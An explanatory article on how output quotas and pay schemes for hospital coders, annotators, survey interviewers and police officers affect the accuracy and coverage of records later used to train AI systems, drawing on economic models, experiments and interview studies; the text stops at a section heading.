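# How collection quotas on human data gatherers distort the datasets AI systems learn from

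## What is a collection quota, and where does it touch AI training data?

In Alberta, Canada, hospital coders read the charts of discharged patients and translate them into standard diagnosis codes, under a quota of about 25 charts a day. *Barriers to data quality resulting from the process of coding health information* (Lucyk, Tang and Quan, 2017) reports interviews with 28 of these coders, one of whom said managers called people into the office for missing the quota.

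A *collection quota* is the number of records that an employer or client expects one person to produce in a set time. That person, here called a *gatherer*, may be a hospital coder, an annotator who draws boxes around cars in photographs, an interviewer, someone who records movements for a robotics company, a police officer who fills in a form after each street stop, or a doctor who enters diagnoses. AI systems later learn from many of these records. Gatherers under pressure to meet a quota may work less accurately, choose the easiest cases, or make records up.

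### The forms a quota takes

Alberta's 25 charts are a formal minimum, the simplest kind of collection quota. An employer can also set a goal and tie pay or discipline to it. In October 2026, the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 published *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”*, a set of interviews that includes a man in Guangzhou who records household tasks for robot training. He said the company paid the full day rate of 100 yuan only to people who met targets for both hours at work and hours of usable footage.

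A time allowance per item is a quota expressed as time instead of a number of items. Chandhiramowuli, in *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, reports that a senior annotation manager in India gave six seconds as the "industry standard" for drawing a box around an object in an image, which comes to 600 boxes an hour. The client and the annotation company agree on an "average handling time" of this sort before a project starts, and deadlines follow from it. Similarly, a quota of 25 charts in a working day of seven and a half hours leaves 18 minutes for each chart.

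An employer's name for a target is a poor guide to how strictly it is enforced. New York's law on police quotas (New York State Senate, *Discrimination against employees for failure to meet certain ticket quotas*) covers "a specific number" of tickets, arrests or stops within a specified period. The state's warehouse law (New York State Senate, *§ 780. Definitions*) also covers performance standards that employees may be penalised for missing. In October 2011 the New York City Police Department issued an order that set no fixed number but said supervisors "can and must set performance goals" for enforcement. The New York Civil Liberties Union objected that this sounded like "management-speak for a quota system". The department described its new programme as a move away from simply counting summonses and arrests, towards asking whether officers dealt with their precinct's problems. *Recommendation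 Regarding NYPD Performance Evaluation System* (Zimroth, 2017), written by the court's monitor of the department, quotes a federal judge who read the order to mean that officers whose numbers stayed low were to face increasingly serious discipline.

An officer who expects discipline for a low count has a reason to raise it, even if the order doesn't call the count a quota. This is the argument for a wide definition, and regulators elsewhere have accepted it. Washington State's labour agency, L&I, tells employers that a performance standard can fall under its rules even if it isn't called a "quota". But a wide definition groups goals that carry a small bonus with minimums that people can lose their jobs for missing, and a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

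A *piece rate*, which is pay per finished item rather than per hour, sets no quota, but a worker who needs a certain income will soon work out how many items that takes. Pay per "valid hour" of footage is also a piece rate. 易 (2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, describes a Chinese platform that offers a base rate of 20 yuan for each valid hour and removes footage that fails inspection, so workers earn nothing for time spent on rejected clips. The same article describes a seamstress whose factory pays her an extra 10 yuan for every hour she wears a head camera during her ordinary work. This is hourly pay, with no target for the footage.

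A *group quota*, by contrast, is the number of records that a dataset's designers require from a given group of people to improve the dataset's coverage. A company building a collection of face images might ask for images of 500 people over 70. The same contract can include both group quotas and collection quotas, and the two can conflict. A recorder who must make twenty recordings a day, five of them of older people, may find that each of those five takes much longer to get than each of the other fifteen.

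### Why employers set quotas

Many gatherers work where no supervisor can watch them, whether they are officers on patrol, people recording themselves folding laundry at home, or annotators logged in from another country. An employer who pays them by the hour and doesn't count their output has little protection against idleness, and a count is often all the employer can see of their work.

New York City made a public-sector version of this case in a labour dispute over police evaluations. According to the Board of Collective Bargaining's *PBA, 6 OCB2d 36* (2013), the city argued that its police department had a "fundamental interest" in ensuring that officers were addressing crime, and that the new reporting rules enabled managers to ensure this. Counting could bring rewards as well as penalties. Under earlier rules, officers involved in enforcement could earn up to four career points a year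 towards investigative posts and other assignments of their choice. The Manhattan Institute's *Ticket Trouble*, an opinion piece against New York's ban on police quotas, gave the example of a captain who tells commanders to press for enforcement because the neighbourhood has a problem with bootleg cigarettes and DVDs. On this view, the ban stops managers from directing staff to the work that needs doing.

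Quotas help organisations price and schedule work. A client that orders a million labelled images wants a price before the work starts, and that price depends on how long each image takes. Alberta's hospitals must submit each month's coded records by the 21st of the following month, so a manager can divide the charts among the coders and the days available to get a daily number for each coder. A large total does not by itself put much pressure on each person. According to 易, the Chinese retailer JD.com announced a plan in April 2026 to gather 10 million hours of video of people in real settings within two years, with up to 600,000 participants. If all 600,000 took part, each would have to contribute an average of just under 17 hours, but with only 60,000 people the average would be about 167.

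Counts also let managers compare workers by a rule everyone knows in advance, which leaves less room for favouritism than a supervisor's impression does. But managers can compare workers on measures other than volume. The New York police system that Zimroth recommended keeping compares officers with colleagues in their precinct, their borough and the whole city, and does not include the number of stops each one made.

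AI models generally need many examples, so slow, careful collection can also make them less accurate. An objection to quotas therefore needs evidence that the loss in data quality does more harm than the gain in quantity does good.

### How records become training data

Many of these systems are trained by *supervised learning*. Developers collect examples and pair each with a label that gives the answer they want, such as a photograph with the outline of a pedestrian in it, or a patient's history with a diagnosis code. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and there may be billions of them. During training, the model computes an answer for an example, and a program measures the gap between that answer and the label. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the gap. After many repetitions, developers can apply the model to cases that no person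 has labelled.

In *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024) write the true relation between a case's features, X, and its outcome, Y, as Y = f(X; Θ) + ε, where Θ is the parameters and ε is chance variation. Training estimates f and Θ only from the records at hand. If a gatherer recorded something other than Y, training fits the model to what the gatherer recorded.

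Testing may not reveal the mistake. Developers usually test a model on a held-back part of the dataset they trained it on, and *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) points out that this makes systematic flaws hard to identify. If annotators skipped half-hidden pedestrians throughout a set of street photographs, the test labels omit those pedestrians too, so a model that misses them is not penalized.

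Gatherers' records reach AI training by two routes. One is data that people make for AI. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling (drawing a box, naming a species), evaluation (scoring an essay, or choosing the better of two chatbot answers) and production (writing a caption for a video). This route also includes recordings of faces and movements. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in southern India where workers wear cameras on their heads while packing aprons, so that developers can train robots on the footage. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports on Memories.ai, a startup that pays gig workers for similar first-person videos and whose customers include three leading AI laboratories.

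The other route is the reuse of *administrative data*, meaning records that an organisation keeps in order to run itself. Hospitals code diagnoses for billing, planning and statistics, and police forces log stops to account for what officers do. Researchers reuse these records because they are large, cheap and already available. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), for example, first developed its text classifier on the Boston police's published records of field stops, then adapted it to incident logs from a British force. A developer who downloads the Boston records has no easy way to tell whether a quota affected them. Unlike a company that orders its own annotation, developers who reuse administrative records also cannot change the terms under which the data was collected.

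### Four kinds of distortion

*Random error* is recording error unrelated to the features of the case. For example, a hurried coder may be equally likely to mistype a digit on any chart. If x represents the features of a case, y the truth and ỹ what the gatherer recorded, random error means that the probability that ỹ differs from y is the same for every x.

With *systematic error*, that probability varies with x, so wrong records are more common for some kinds of cases than for others. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives the example of a factory that monitors one group of workers more closely than the rest and so observes more mistakes in that group, whatever the true rates are. *Upcoding* in medicine is also systematic, because the errors run in one direction. A coder or doctor records more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than the patient's condition supports.

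*Coverage* is how well the cases in a dataset represent the cases the model will be used on. It can be poor even if every record is correct. Two of the practitioners interviewed for *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of annotation for self-driving systems, reported that annotators often skip unusual cases to meet quotas. Survey statisticians such as Puts and colleagues use "coverage error" more narrowly, for faults in the list from which a survey draws its sample. With quotas, poor coverage is more likely to come from the gatherer's choices, such as which street to patrol or which image to leave for later.

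*Fabrication* means knowingly recording something that did not happen or that the gatherer did not observe. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) reports that several prolific crowdworkers submitted labels for its dataset of Reddit posts without reading the text.

Unlike the other distortions, fabrication is defined by how a record was made, and it can produce different kinds of error. A worker who clicks at random produces something close to random error, while one who always picks the most common answer produces systematic error, because they are right most of the time but wrong on the rare cases.

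All four can occur without a quota. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources: annotators who do not follow the instructions, ambiguous instructions, data that do not contain the answer, questions that depend on personal judgement, and annotators unsuited to the task. Time pressure could plausibly worsen the first, but a longer deadline seems unlikely to help when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to read.

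To show that a record is wrong, an investigator needs something to compare it with. A *reference record* is an independent record of the same events, such as a device counter, a court file or a second reading of a patient's chart. Agreement between annotators is a weaker check, because people who hurry in the same way may make the same mistakes. Where no reference record exists, investigators can use *paradata*, data about how somebody made a record, such as time stamps, duration, location and the identity of the person who entered it. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), for instance, computes the seconds between each annotator's consecutive labels. For police data, investigators can also use the *hit rate*, the share of stops or searches that find what officers were looking for. If 8 of 100 searches for weapons find one, the hit rate is 8 per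 cent.

### From quota to model

The case against quotas in AI data depends on a causal chain from the quota to the gatherer's behaviour, then to the record, the dataset and the model. For example, a police officer who is two stops short of a monthly target on the last evening of the month might stop a man who would otherwise have walked past, and fill in a form with a reason for the stop. The form would become a row in the department's database, along with rows from colleagues who were also short of their targets. A developer might later train a model on that database to predict where officers will find offences.

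A stop quota doesn't always distort what an AI system learns. The officer may ignore the target, or the extra stop may be well founded. The additional rows may be too few to matter among hundreds of thousands, or the developer may use the data for something unrelated to stops.

Most studies observe only one link in the chain from quota to trained model. Interviews like those of Lucyk and colleagues record what coders believe a quota does to their work, but do not compare the codes with the charts. Audits do make that kind of comparison. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026), for example, found that errors in commercial property records were not random, but an audit like this can show that records are wrong without showing why. Machine-learning researchers often corrupt a clean dataset on purpose and retrain the model, so their experiments involve no gatherer or quota. Combining these studies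 into one account requires inference, which is weakest where the links do not match. Errors that a researcher scatters through a dataset by computer, for instance, may be quite unlike those of a tired coder rushing to meet a quota.

Poor documentation makes it harder to link quotas to datasets. Harvey and colleagues note that many papers presenting annotated data do not describe the annotation process at all. Later users therefore often cannot find out whether the annotators were working to a quota.

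## Does pressure for output lower the quality of data?

A collection quota rewards gatherers for the part of their work that an employer can count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a worker whose employer wants several things but can measure only some of them. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get more drilling in basic skills and less work on curiosity and writing, which the tests don't capture. For an annotator, the measured part of the job might be the number of boxes drawn, and the unmeasured part how closely each box fits its object.

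### A job that is only partly measured

In a version with two tasks, let t₁ be the effort an annotator puts into labeling more images and t₂ the effort put into labeling them carefully. The employer sees only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random measurement error. Pay is w = αx + β, where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each extra unit of measured output. C(t₁, t₂) is the tiredness and boredom that the effort causes the worker.

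The worker adds each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns. For output, this happens when α = C₁, where C₁ is the cost of slightly more effort on output. Care earns nothing, so the worker stops when C₂, the cost of slightly more care, is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a limit, so the worker still takes some care. For the same reason, a worker on a fixed wage will do a certain amount of work and divide it between the tasks as the employer asks.

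If the employer raises α, the worker puts more effort into output. If output and care draw on the same hours and attention, care becomes more tiring, C₂ rises above zero, and the worker cuts back on care until C₂ is zero again. In the extreme case, a minute is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so a worker who earns something for output and nothing for care spends no time on care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without care, the best contract in this case is a flat wage.

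In milder cases some reward for output makes sense. Its best size is

α = (B₁ − sB₂) / (1 + rσ²k)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of slightly more effort on output and on care, and s is the amount of care the worker gives up for each extra unit of effort on output. The denominator shrinks the reward when the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the worker dislikes risk (r), and k is how quickly extra effort on output becomes tiring. Suppose a unit of effort is worth 10 to the employer when spent on output and 15 when spent on care. If the worker gives up half a unit of care for each extra unit of effort on output, the numerator is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, and a small reward is worthwhile. If the worker gives up 0.8 of a unit, the numerator is 10 − 12 = −2, and the employer would do better to discourage output.

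More effort on output can also make care easier, in which case s is negative and the employer should reward output more strongly. Practice might have this effect on annotators. Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Much Ado About Time* that their crowd workers did better as they became more familiar with the tasks.

An employer can also measure quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are relatively rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality carefully. Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, cite Safelite, a company that fits car windscreens, where productivity rose by 44 per cent after a switch from hourly wages to piece rates, under a policy that discouraged shoddy work. But workers whose quality is monitored may neglect something else, such as the shared machines in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.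 A data company that checks every label for accuracy may still have annotators who leave the awkward images to somebody else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to divide the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. In annotation, people with a quota might draw the boxes and people without one correct them.

In the model, pay rises steadily with output. A quota usually works as a threshold instead, with a penalty for falling short and possibly no reward for exceeding it. A gatherer who can comfortably meet the quota with careful work therefore has no reason to hurry, but one whose quota is higher than careful work allows does.

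### From 480 labels to 800

Suppose a careful label takes 60 seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time, while a hurried one takes 20 seconds and is right 80 per cent of the time. In eight hours, a worker can make 480 careful labels. If the employer demands 800, the worker can make only 320 carefully and has to hurry the other 480.

| Labels in eight hours | Careful | Hurried | Right | Wrong | Share right |
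|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 480 | 0 | 456 | 24 | 95% |
| 800 | 320 | 480 | 688 | 112 | 86% |
| 1,440 | 0 | 1,440 | 1,152 | 288 | 80% |

The quota of 800 produces 232 more correct labels and 88 more wrong ones. Only 72.5 per cent of the net gain of 320 labels is correct, compared with 80 per cent for hurried work, because the worker makes time for the additional labels by rushing some that would have had a full minute. Whether a developer should still prefer the larger set depends on how much the 88 additional errors harm the model.

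The figures also hold only if the worker rushes images at random. A worker who rushes only the easy ones will lose less accuracy than the table shows, and one who rushes the hard ones because they are tedious will lose more and make systematic errors.

A worker could also click without looking. If a blind click takes two seconds, the worker could meet the quota of 800 in the same day with 468 careful labels and 332 blind clicks. With two equally common answers, half of the blind clicks would be right by chance, and about 76 per cent of the whole set would be correct. The worker would give up only 12 careful labels to make time for the blind clicks. Someone who dislikes rushing more than cheating would find it easier to meet the quota by fabricating labels.

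### False claims by people who missed a goal

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether people who miss a goal lie about it. In each of seven one-minute rounds, 154 undergraduates made as many English words as they could from seven letters. The researchers told one group to do their best, gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, and gave a third the same goal plus $2 for each round they met it. The goal was hard, at the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot study.

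Afterwards the students checked their own words with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had reached nine. They put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so it seemed that nobody could compare the two. But a final round had used different letters for each student, which let the researchers match the papers without knowing anyone's name.

| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and $2 |
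|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who made a false claim | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

The goals clearly increased false claims, but the differences in output were small enough to be chance (p = 0.12). Students with a cash reward made more false claims than those with only a goal, but the difference was not statistically significant.

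In both groups with a goal, students claimed to have reached nine words when they hadn't significantly more often than they failed to claim rounds in which they had. In the group without a goal, the two errors were about equally common. Careless counting could explain some of the false claims, but it should have produced both errors at about the same rate in every group.

Students lied most when they had nearly succeeded. Those who lied only some of the time had made an average of 7.46 words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the rounds they reported honestly. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify to oneself and that a near miss is more painful to admit. They advise managers to watch employees most closely near a goal or a deadline. In data collection, this would mean giving the most scrutiny to the last few records before a gatherer reaches the quota.

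An annotation platform usually counts labels itself, so an annotator who is two short can't just claim to have finished, as some of the students did, but would have to submit two more labels, honest or not. The experiment applies better to gatherers who report their own hours or output, or who record events nobody else sees. Schweitzer and colleagues doubted that goals would cause much cheating in workplaces where managers can see what people produce. Even among the students with cash at stake, more than two-thirds made no false claim.

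The one-minute rounds may also have hidden a benefit of goals. Goals are thought to work mainly by making people persist, and the students had no time to do so. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a review of nearly 400 studies, most of which concerned the gains from specific, difficult goals. In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues later argued that researchers had overstated those gains and paid too little attention to the harm. Two leading advocates of goal setting objected, and Ordóñez and colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009) that a goal is like "a potent medication", with both benefits and side effects.

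### Interviewers who earn by the interview or by the hour

Survey interviewers are closer to the gatherers who produce training data, because they record what other people say. In the summer of 2011, researchers at the University of Giessen in Germany hired 78 students to interview other students on campus (Landrock 2017, *How Interviewer Effects Differ in Real and Falsified Survey Data*). They carried out 710 interviews, which had 62 questions and took half an hour on average. Half of the interviewers earned €8 per completed interview and the other half €12 an hour. The two rates are equal if each interview takes 40 minutes, including the time spent finding someone to talk to, so interviewers paid per interview earned more per hour if they were quicker than that.

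Winker, Menold and colleagues report in *A Method for ex-post Identification of Falsifications in Survey Data* that interviewers on hourly pay left fewer questions unanswered and recorded more political activities per respondent than those on piece rates. In a separate analysis of the experiment, *Interviewer effects in real and falsified interviews* (Winker, Kruse and colleagues, 2015) examined how pay related to interview length and several indicators of data quality. Landrock takes the higher activity count as a sign that hourly pay produces more complete data. This is plausible, since interviewers on piece rates have a reason to hurry respondents through a list of twelve activities. But there was no independent record of respondents' political activities, so the longer lists may not be more accurate.

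The researchers then asked the same interviewers to fake 710 more interviews in a laboratory, this time for €3 per interview or €9 an hour. Each interviewer received a short description of a real respondent, whom another student had interviewed, and filled in the questionnaire as that person might have. In an example Winker and colleagues give, fakers on hourly pay more often chose answers that let them skip later questions. This does not fit their interpretation that people faking by the hour chose answers that would draw out the work. Landrock found no significant effect of pay on the faked answers about income or political participation. The estimated difference in faked monthly income was about €2, with a standard error of €23.

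The Giessen experiment tests whether piece rates make honest interviewers less thorough, and it provides modest evidence that they do. It can't show whether piece rates lead interviewers to fabricate, because the researchers recorded the real interviews and checked the recordings, which left little room for cheating, and all the fakers were following instructions.

Some of the same researchers later ran a field experiment in which interviewers had more room to cut corners. Menold, Landrock and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Payment and Respondents' Participation on Interviewers' Accuracy*, varied the pay, the respondents' willingness to take part, and whether interviewers had reason to think falsification was acceptable. Interviewers on hourly pay departed less often from the prescribed routine and did better work. Some departures involved ignoring instructions on whom to contact and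 how to recruit them, which can reduce a survey's coverage even if interviewers record every answer correctly. Quality was also higher with cooperative respondents than with those who broke off. Menold and colleagues concluded that difficult tasks may make interviewers less accurate, and they recommend hourly pay.

In another trial, reported in *The Effects of Differential Interviewer Incentives on a Field Data Collection Effort*, Rosen, Murphy and colleagues (2011) gave field interviewers a cash bonus for each interview they completed. Higher payments led neither to more effort nor to more success in persuading people to take part, perhaps because interviewers only partly control whether a stranger agrees to an interview. The trial is good evidence that a bonus does not always create pressure, but weaker evidence that pressure is harmless, because Rosen and colleagues measured effort and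 cooperation and not whether the recorded answers were true.

### Pay and instructions in crowd work

Researchers can vary pay more cheaply on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for small sums. Mao and colleagues summarise a study by Mason and Watts (2009), who paid workers a fixed sum per task and let them do as many as they liked. Workers on higher rates did more tasks but did them no better. Mason and Watts also found that workers put in more effort when they were paid only for finishing a bundle of tasks than when they were paid for each task. They called the bundle scheme a "quota", but it is a collection quota only if workers also have to finish the bundle in a set time.

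In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, workers looked at graphs of the brightness of distant stars and drew boxes around the dips that appear when a planet passes in front. The researchers paid some workers per graph, others per box and others for their time, but kept total pay roughly equal. They had added simulated planets to 250 of the 1,000 graphs, so they knew the right answers for those. Each payment method encourages a different kind of bad work, so the researchers required at least five seconds on each graph, allowed at most eight boxes per graph, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity.

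Mao and colleagues found that the quality of the work and the time people spent on it differed significantly between pay rules. They concluded that an employer with a fixed budget can use the pay rule to trade accuracy against speed. They also found that, with the right incentives, paid workers could match the accuracy of the volunteers who had originally done the task. Workers also responded to more than money, and a significant proportion said they had stopped because they were worried about the quality of their work.

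Paying for accuracy can help, but the results are mixed. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013), Yin, Chen and Sun found that the size of a performance reward affected neither quality nor effort when workers had nothing to compare it with. When the reward changed between two similar tasks, quality rose or fell with it. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Shaw, Horton and Chen got the best results when pay depended on how well workers predicted each other's answers. This rule needs no reference record, but it rewards agreement, so a worker who notices something the others missed gains nothing by reporting it.

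Clear instructions can improve accuracy more than bonus pay does. Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, randomly assigned 307 annotators to clear rules, incomplete rules or vague standards for labelling images. Within each group, some annotators received only the base pay of £4.50, while others could earn an extra £3 for accuracy. Annotators with clear rules were 14 per cent more accurate than those with vague standards, and the bonus raised accuracy by 3 per cent. Annotators with both clear rules and the bonus were the most accurate, with about 87 per cent of their labels correct.

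This group was also the slowest, averaging 3.4 seconds per image, 32 per cent longer than the quickest group, which had vague standards and no bonus. Those times amount to about 1,060 and 1,400 images an hour. If a manager set the quickest group's pace as the quota for everyone, annotators with clear rules and an accuracy bonus would fall about a quarter short. To meet the quota, they would have to read the rules less carefully or stop applying some of them.

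### Fast work that was good enough

In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna and colleagues (2016) deliberately made workers label too fast to get everything right, by showing them items in a rapid slideshow. An algorithm modelled the workers' errors and recovered the labels they had meant to give. With this method, workers verified images and judged the sentiment of texts 10.2 times as fast as before, detected topics 10.75 times as fast, and judged whether words were similar 6.23 times as fast. When they had to choose among several categories instead of answering yes or no, they were 8.26 times as fast. Krishna and colleagues concluded that for many purposes the same money could buy a dataset ten times as large.

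Sigurdsson and colleagues also found that several quick passes can be better than slow, thorough work. They asked workers to identify which of 157 household activities appeared in videos, most of them about 30 seconds long. One method asked a single question per viewing. The other asked 52 at once, far more than anyone can hold in mind, and the researchers accepted that workers would miss some activities. The long list took about half the time (3.8 minutes per video against 7.1), and workers found more of the known activities (76.7 per cent against 66.7). The proportion of their answers that were correct was almost the same (83.8 per cent with the long list and 83.0 with single questions).

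The long list did better because several workers could go through it in the time that single questions took. If workers miss things independently, and each notices a given activity with probability r in a pass that takes time t, then the chance that at least one worker notices it within a total time T is 1 − (1 − r)^(T/t). Three workers who each notice only half the activities would together notice 87.5 per cent. False answers accumulate in the same way, but Sigurdsson and colleagues thought that long lists kept these down because workers who had already ticked several activities felt less need to find another.

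Whether repeated labels make up for haste depends on how much accuracy a person loses with each second saved. In the earlier example, three 20-second labels take as long as one careful label. If the answer is yes or no and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the careful label. But if a hurried label took only six seconds and was as accurate as the 20-second one, nine would fit into 54 seconds, and their majority would be right 98 per cent of the time.

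Both methods depend on researchers expecting errors and planning for them. A company that sets a quota of 800 labels to cover 800 images has only one label for each image and nothing to compare it with. Even with several labels per image, a majority vote does not remove a mistake that most of the hurried workers share.

Sigurdsson and colleagues found that workers who took longer were only slightly better at finding activities (a correlation of 0.23) and no better at avoiding false ones (0.04). This result also seems to favour speed, but the workers chose their own pace. A slow worker may be careful, struggling or distracted, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a quota made the careful ones work faster.

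### Difficulty, checking and the pay rule

The experiments do not support a general rule that pressure makes data worse. Speed increased most in tasks that people can do almost at a glance, such as confirming that a photograph contains a dog. For tasks that require searching, comparing or persuading, more time is likely to produce a better record, which fits the findings of Menold and colleagues on uncooperative respondents.

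Most quotas also set the same number for easy and hard cases. If an Alberta hospital coder handles 25 charts a day and five are complicated enough to need 40 minutes each, that leaves 12.5 minutes for each of the other 20. If the coder instead gives every chart the average of 18 minutes, the errors will be systematic, concentrated in the complicated charts of patients with several illnesses.

Pressure can change the kind of error as well as the number. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* (Iannessi, Beaumont and colleagues, 2024) describes a radiologist's decision as a compromise between missed disease and false alarms. It reproduces an earlier classification of radiologists' errors, in which 42 per cent were failures to see something visible, 22 per cent came from ending the search after a first finding, and 1 per cent came from over-reading the image. A radiologist who has to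 finish sooner will probably end more searches early, which would add misses rather than false alarms. Paying per finding, as Mao and colleagues did with one group, creates the opposite temptation, to report too much.

Checking seems to strongly influence whether people cheat. The students who lied about their word counts thought nobody could find out, and Safelite combined its piece rates with a policy against bad work. Checks work only on what they cover, though. The five-second minimum that Mao and colleagues set for each graph stops workers from clicking straight through, but they can still wait five seconds and click without looking.

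Interviewers worked more carefully when paid by the hour than when paid per interview, and higher piece rates increased the amount of crowd work but not its quality. Accuracy bonuses helped in some experiments, though only a little in the one by Laux and colleagues. An hourly wage does not remove the pressure if the employer also sets a daily minimum, as many employers of data gatherers do. Such a minimum can probably have a larger effect than the experiments suggest. Their participants were largely students and online workers, who could easily quit, whereas a coder or police officer who keeps missing the minimum may face discipline.

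## What do speed targets do to paid annotation for AI?

AI developers buy much of their annotation from specialist firms, called vendors, whose employees work to a rate the client has approved. One such rate is the six seconds per box that a manager in India described to Chandhiramowuli.

Two studies describe how Indian vendors set and enforce targets. *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) is based on interviews with 25 annotators, ten people who managed annotation and twelve who used the results. Most of the annotators labelled images and video for self-driving cars. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws on 160 hours of observation at two annotation centres in the summer of 2022. Neither team compared labels made under different targets, so the studies are better evidence of how targets work than of how many errors they cause.

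### From the client's order to the annotator's target

In the company that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues studied, a head office in Bangalore won the contracts and passed the work to centres in smaller towns. Managers there dealt with the client, team leads ran groups of about eight to ten annotators, and senior annotators checked the work. Some clients paid for a fixed volume, such as 50,000 tasks a day, and others paid for a fixed number of full-time workers.

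When a new kind of task arrived, some annotators tried it for an hour or so, and the centre proposed their average speed to the client as the target. On one mapping project, the target from the trial was 50 tasks an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70. Centres had a reason to give in because their managers usually hoped for more work from the same client. One centre started with a team of five on a single project for a large corporation, and ten years later more than 1,500 of its annotators worked for that client.

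A one-hour trial also can't measure how tired people get. A senior manager told the researchers that annotators could not sustain a one-hour pace when they did the same task all day, every day. Team leads nevertheless checked output by the hour, and one told annotators they could go to lunch only after finishing 25 tasks. A junior team lead, whose project had a target of 250 products a day, worried that annotators who had matched only 30 or 40 in the morning would rush in the afternoon and make more errors.

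At the firms in Wang and colleagues' study, team leads set targets from past projects or from the average output of a sample of annotators. A target set at the average puts roughly half the team below it from the start. Firms commonly raised the target as soon as most people could meet it. One annotator's daily target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time per image from 16 minutes to just over seven.

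Annotators can meet part of such an increase through practice. One annotator spent two weeks working out the keyboard shortcuts in the company's software, which the training had left out, and became much faster. But practice can't make up for a target set without regard to the difficulty of the task. Another annotator had to label the same number of images each day whether the job was to draw boxes around objects or to assign every part of the picture to a category, such as road, tree or pavement, which takes far longer.

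The annotators earned fixed salaries, with no bonus for beating the target. People who fell short stayed until they had finished, and none of those the researchers asked about overtime received pay for it. Annotators also had to correct rejected work the next morning, and the corrections didn't count towards that day's target. This rule gives them some reason to be careful, but they lose time only over errors that a checker finds.

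### Three rounds of checking

Wang and colleagues describe three rounds of checks. A quality checker, usually one for every four or five annotators, reviews every label in every file. A senior checker or team lead then examines a random sample, and the project manager makes a final check before delivery. Scripts also search for missing boxes and labels, but people can catch some errors that scripts miss. For example, one annotation tool shifted boxes out of place shortly before it crashed, and a checker who knew about the crashes could watch for this.

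The people interviewed said accuracy was usually about 98 per cent after all three rounds, and three annotators said their companies demanded no errors at all. The 98 per cent figure, which comes from the industry itself, describes the data after correction, so it doesn't show how accurately annotators work under a target. In an order of 50,000 labels a day, a 2 per cent error rate would leave 1,000 wrong labels daily.

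Accuracy here means agreement with the client's instructions, which may not match what is in the picture. One client rejected a set of images because the annotators had not separated dry grass from gravel, although the original instructions did not ask them to. An annotator pointed out that the distinction sometimes did not matter, such as when a fence would keep the car away from the grass, but the client dismissed this.

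Checkers have quotas too. The annotator whose target reached 65 images said checkers had to get through 250, which leaves just under two minutes per image. At one of the centres that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues visited, a client had hired about 100 people to support its cashierless shops but wasn't paying for any checkers. The centre checked the work at its own expense and reported 99.5 per cent accuracy to the client, hoping to persuade it to pay for checkers.

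Both centres logged how many tasks each annotator completed or how long they took, along with the errors that checkers found. A manager could use these logs to compare error rates before and after a target went up. That would be much better evidence than interviews, but neither study reports such a comparison.

### Skipping the hard ones

An annotator who wants to protect both speed and accuracy can skip difficult items. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues watched a woman try to work out whether a product was a film or a video game. She asked her coworkers, who weren't sure either, and one advised her to press "skip" because a drop in accuracy would lead to a meeting and a lecture.

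Skipping may have prevented a wrong label in this case. If a vendor passes skipped items to someone with more time or knowledge, skipping can improve the data. If the vendor drops them, the dataset loses some of its hardest cases. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that a model could learn most from these ambiguous items, but they don't say how many items annotators skipped or what happened to them.

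Annotators in the United States also skip tasks for lack of time. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them in 2025. More than 60 per cent of those surveyed said they had skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because the time allowance was too short, and 33 per cent said they did so frequently every week.

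Skipping tasks has become harder in some annotation work. Google used to encourage people rating its chatbot's answers to skip specialist topics they did not understand. In late 2024, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, it told them to rate the parts they did understand instead. This improves coverage of specialist topics but probably makes the ratings less reliable.

### What workers say about time limits

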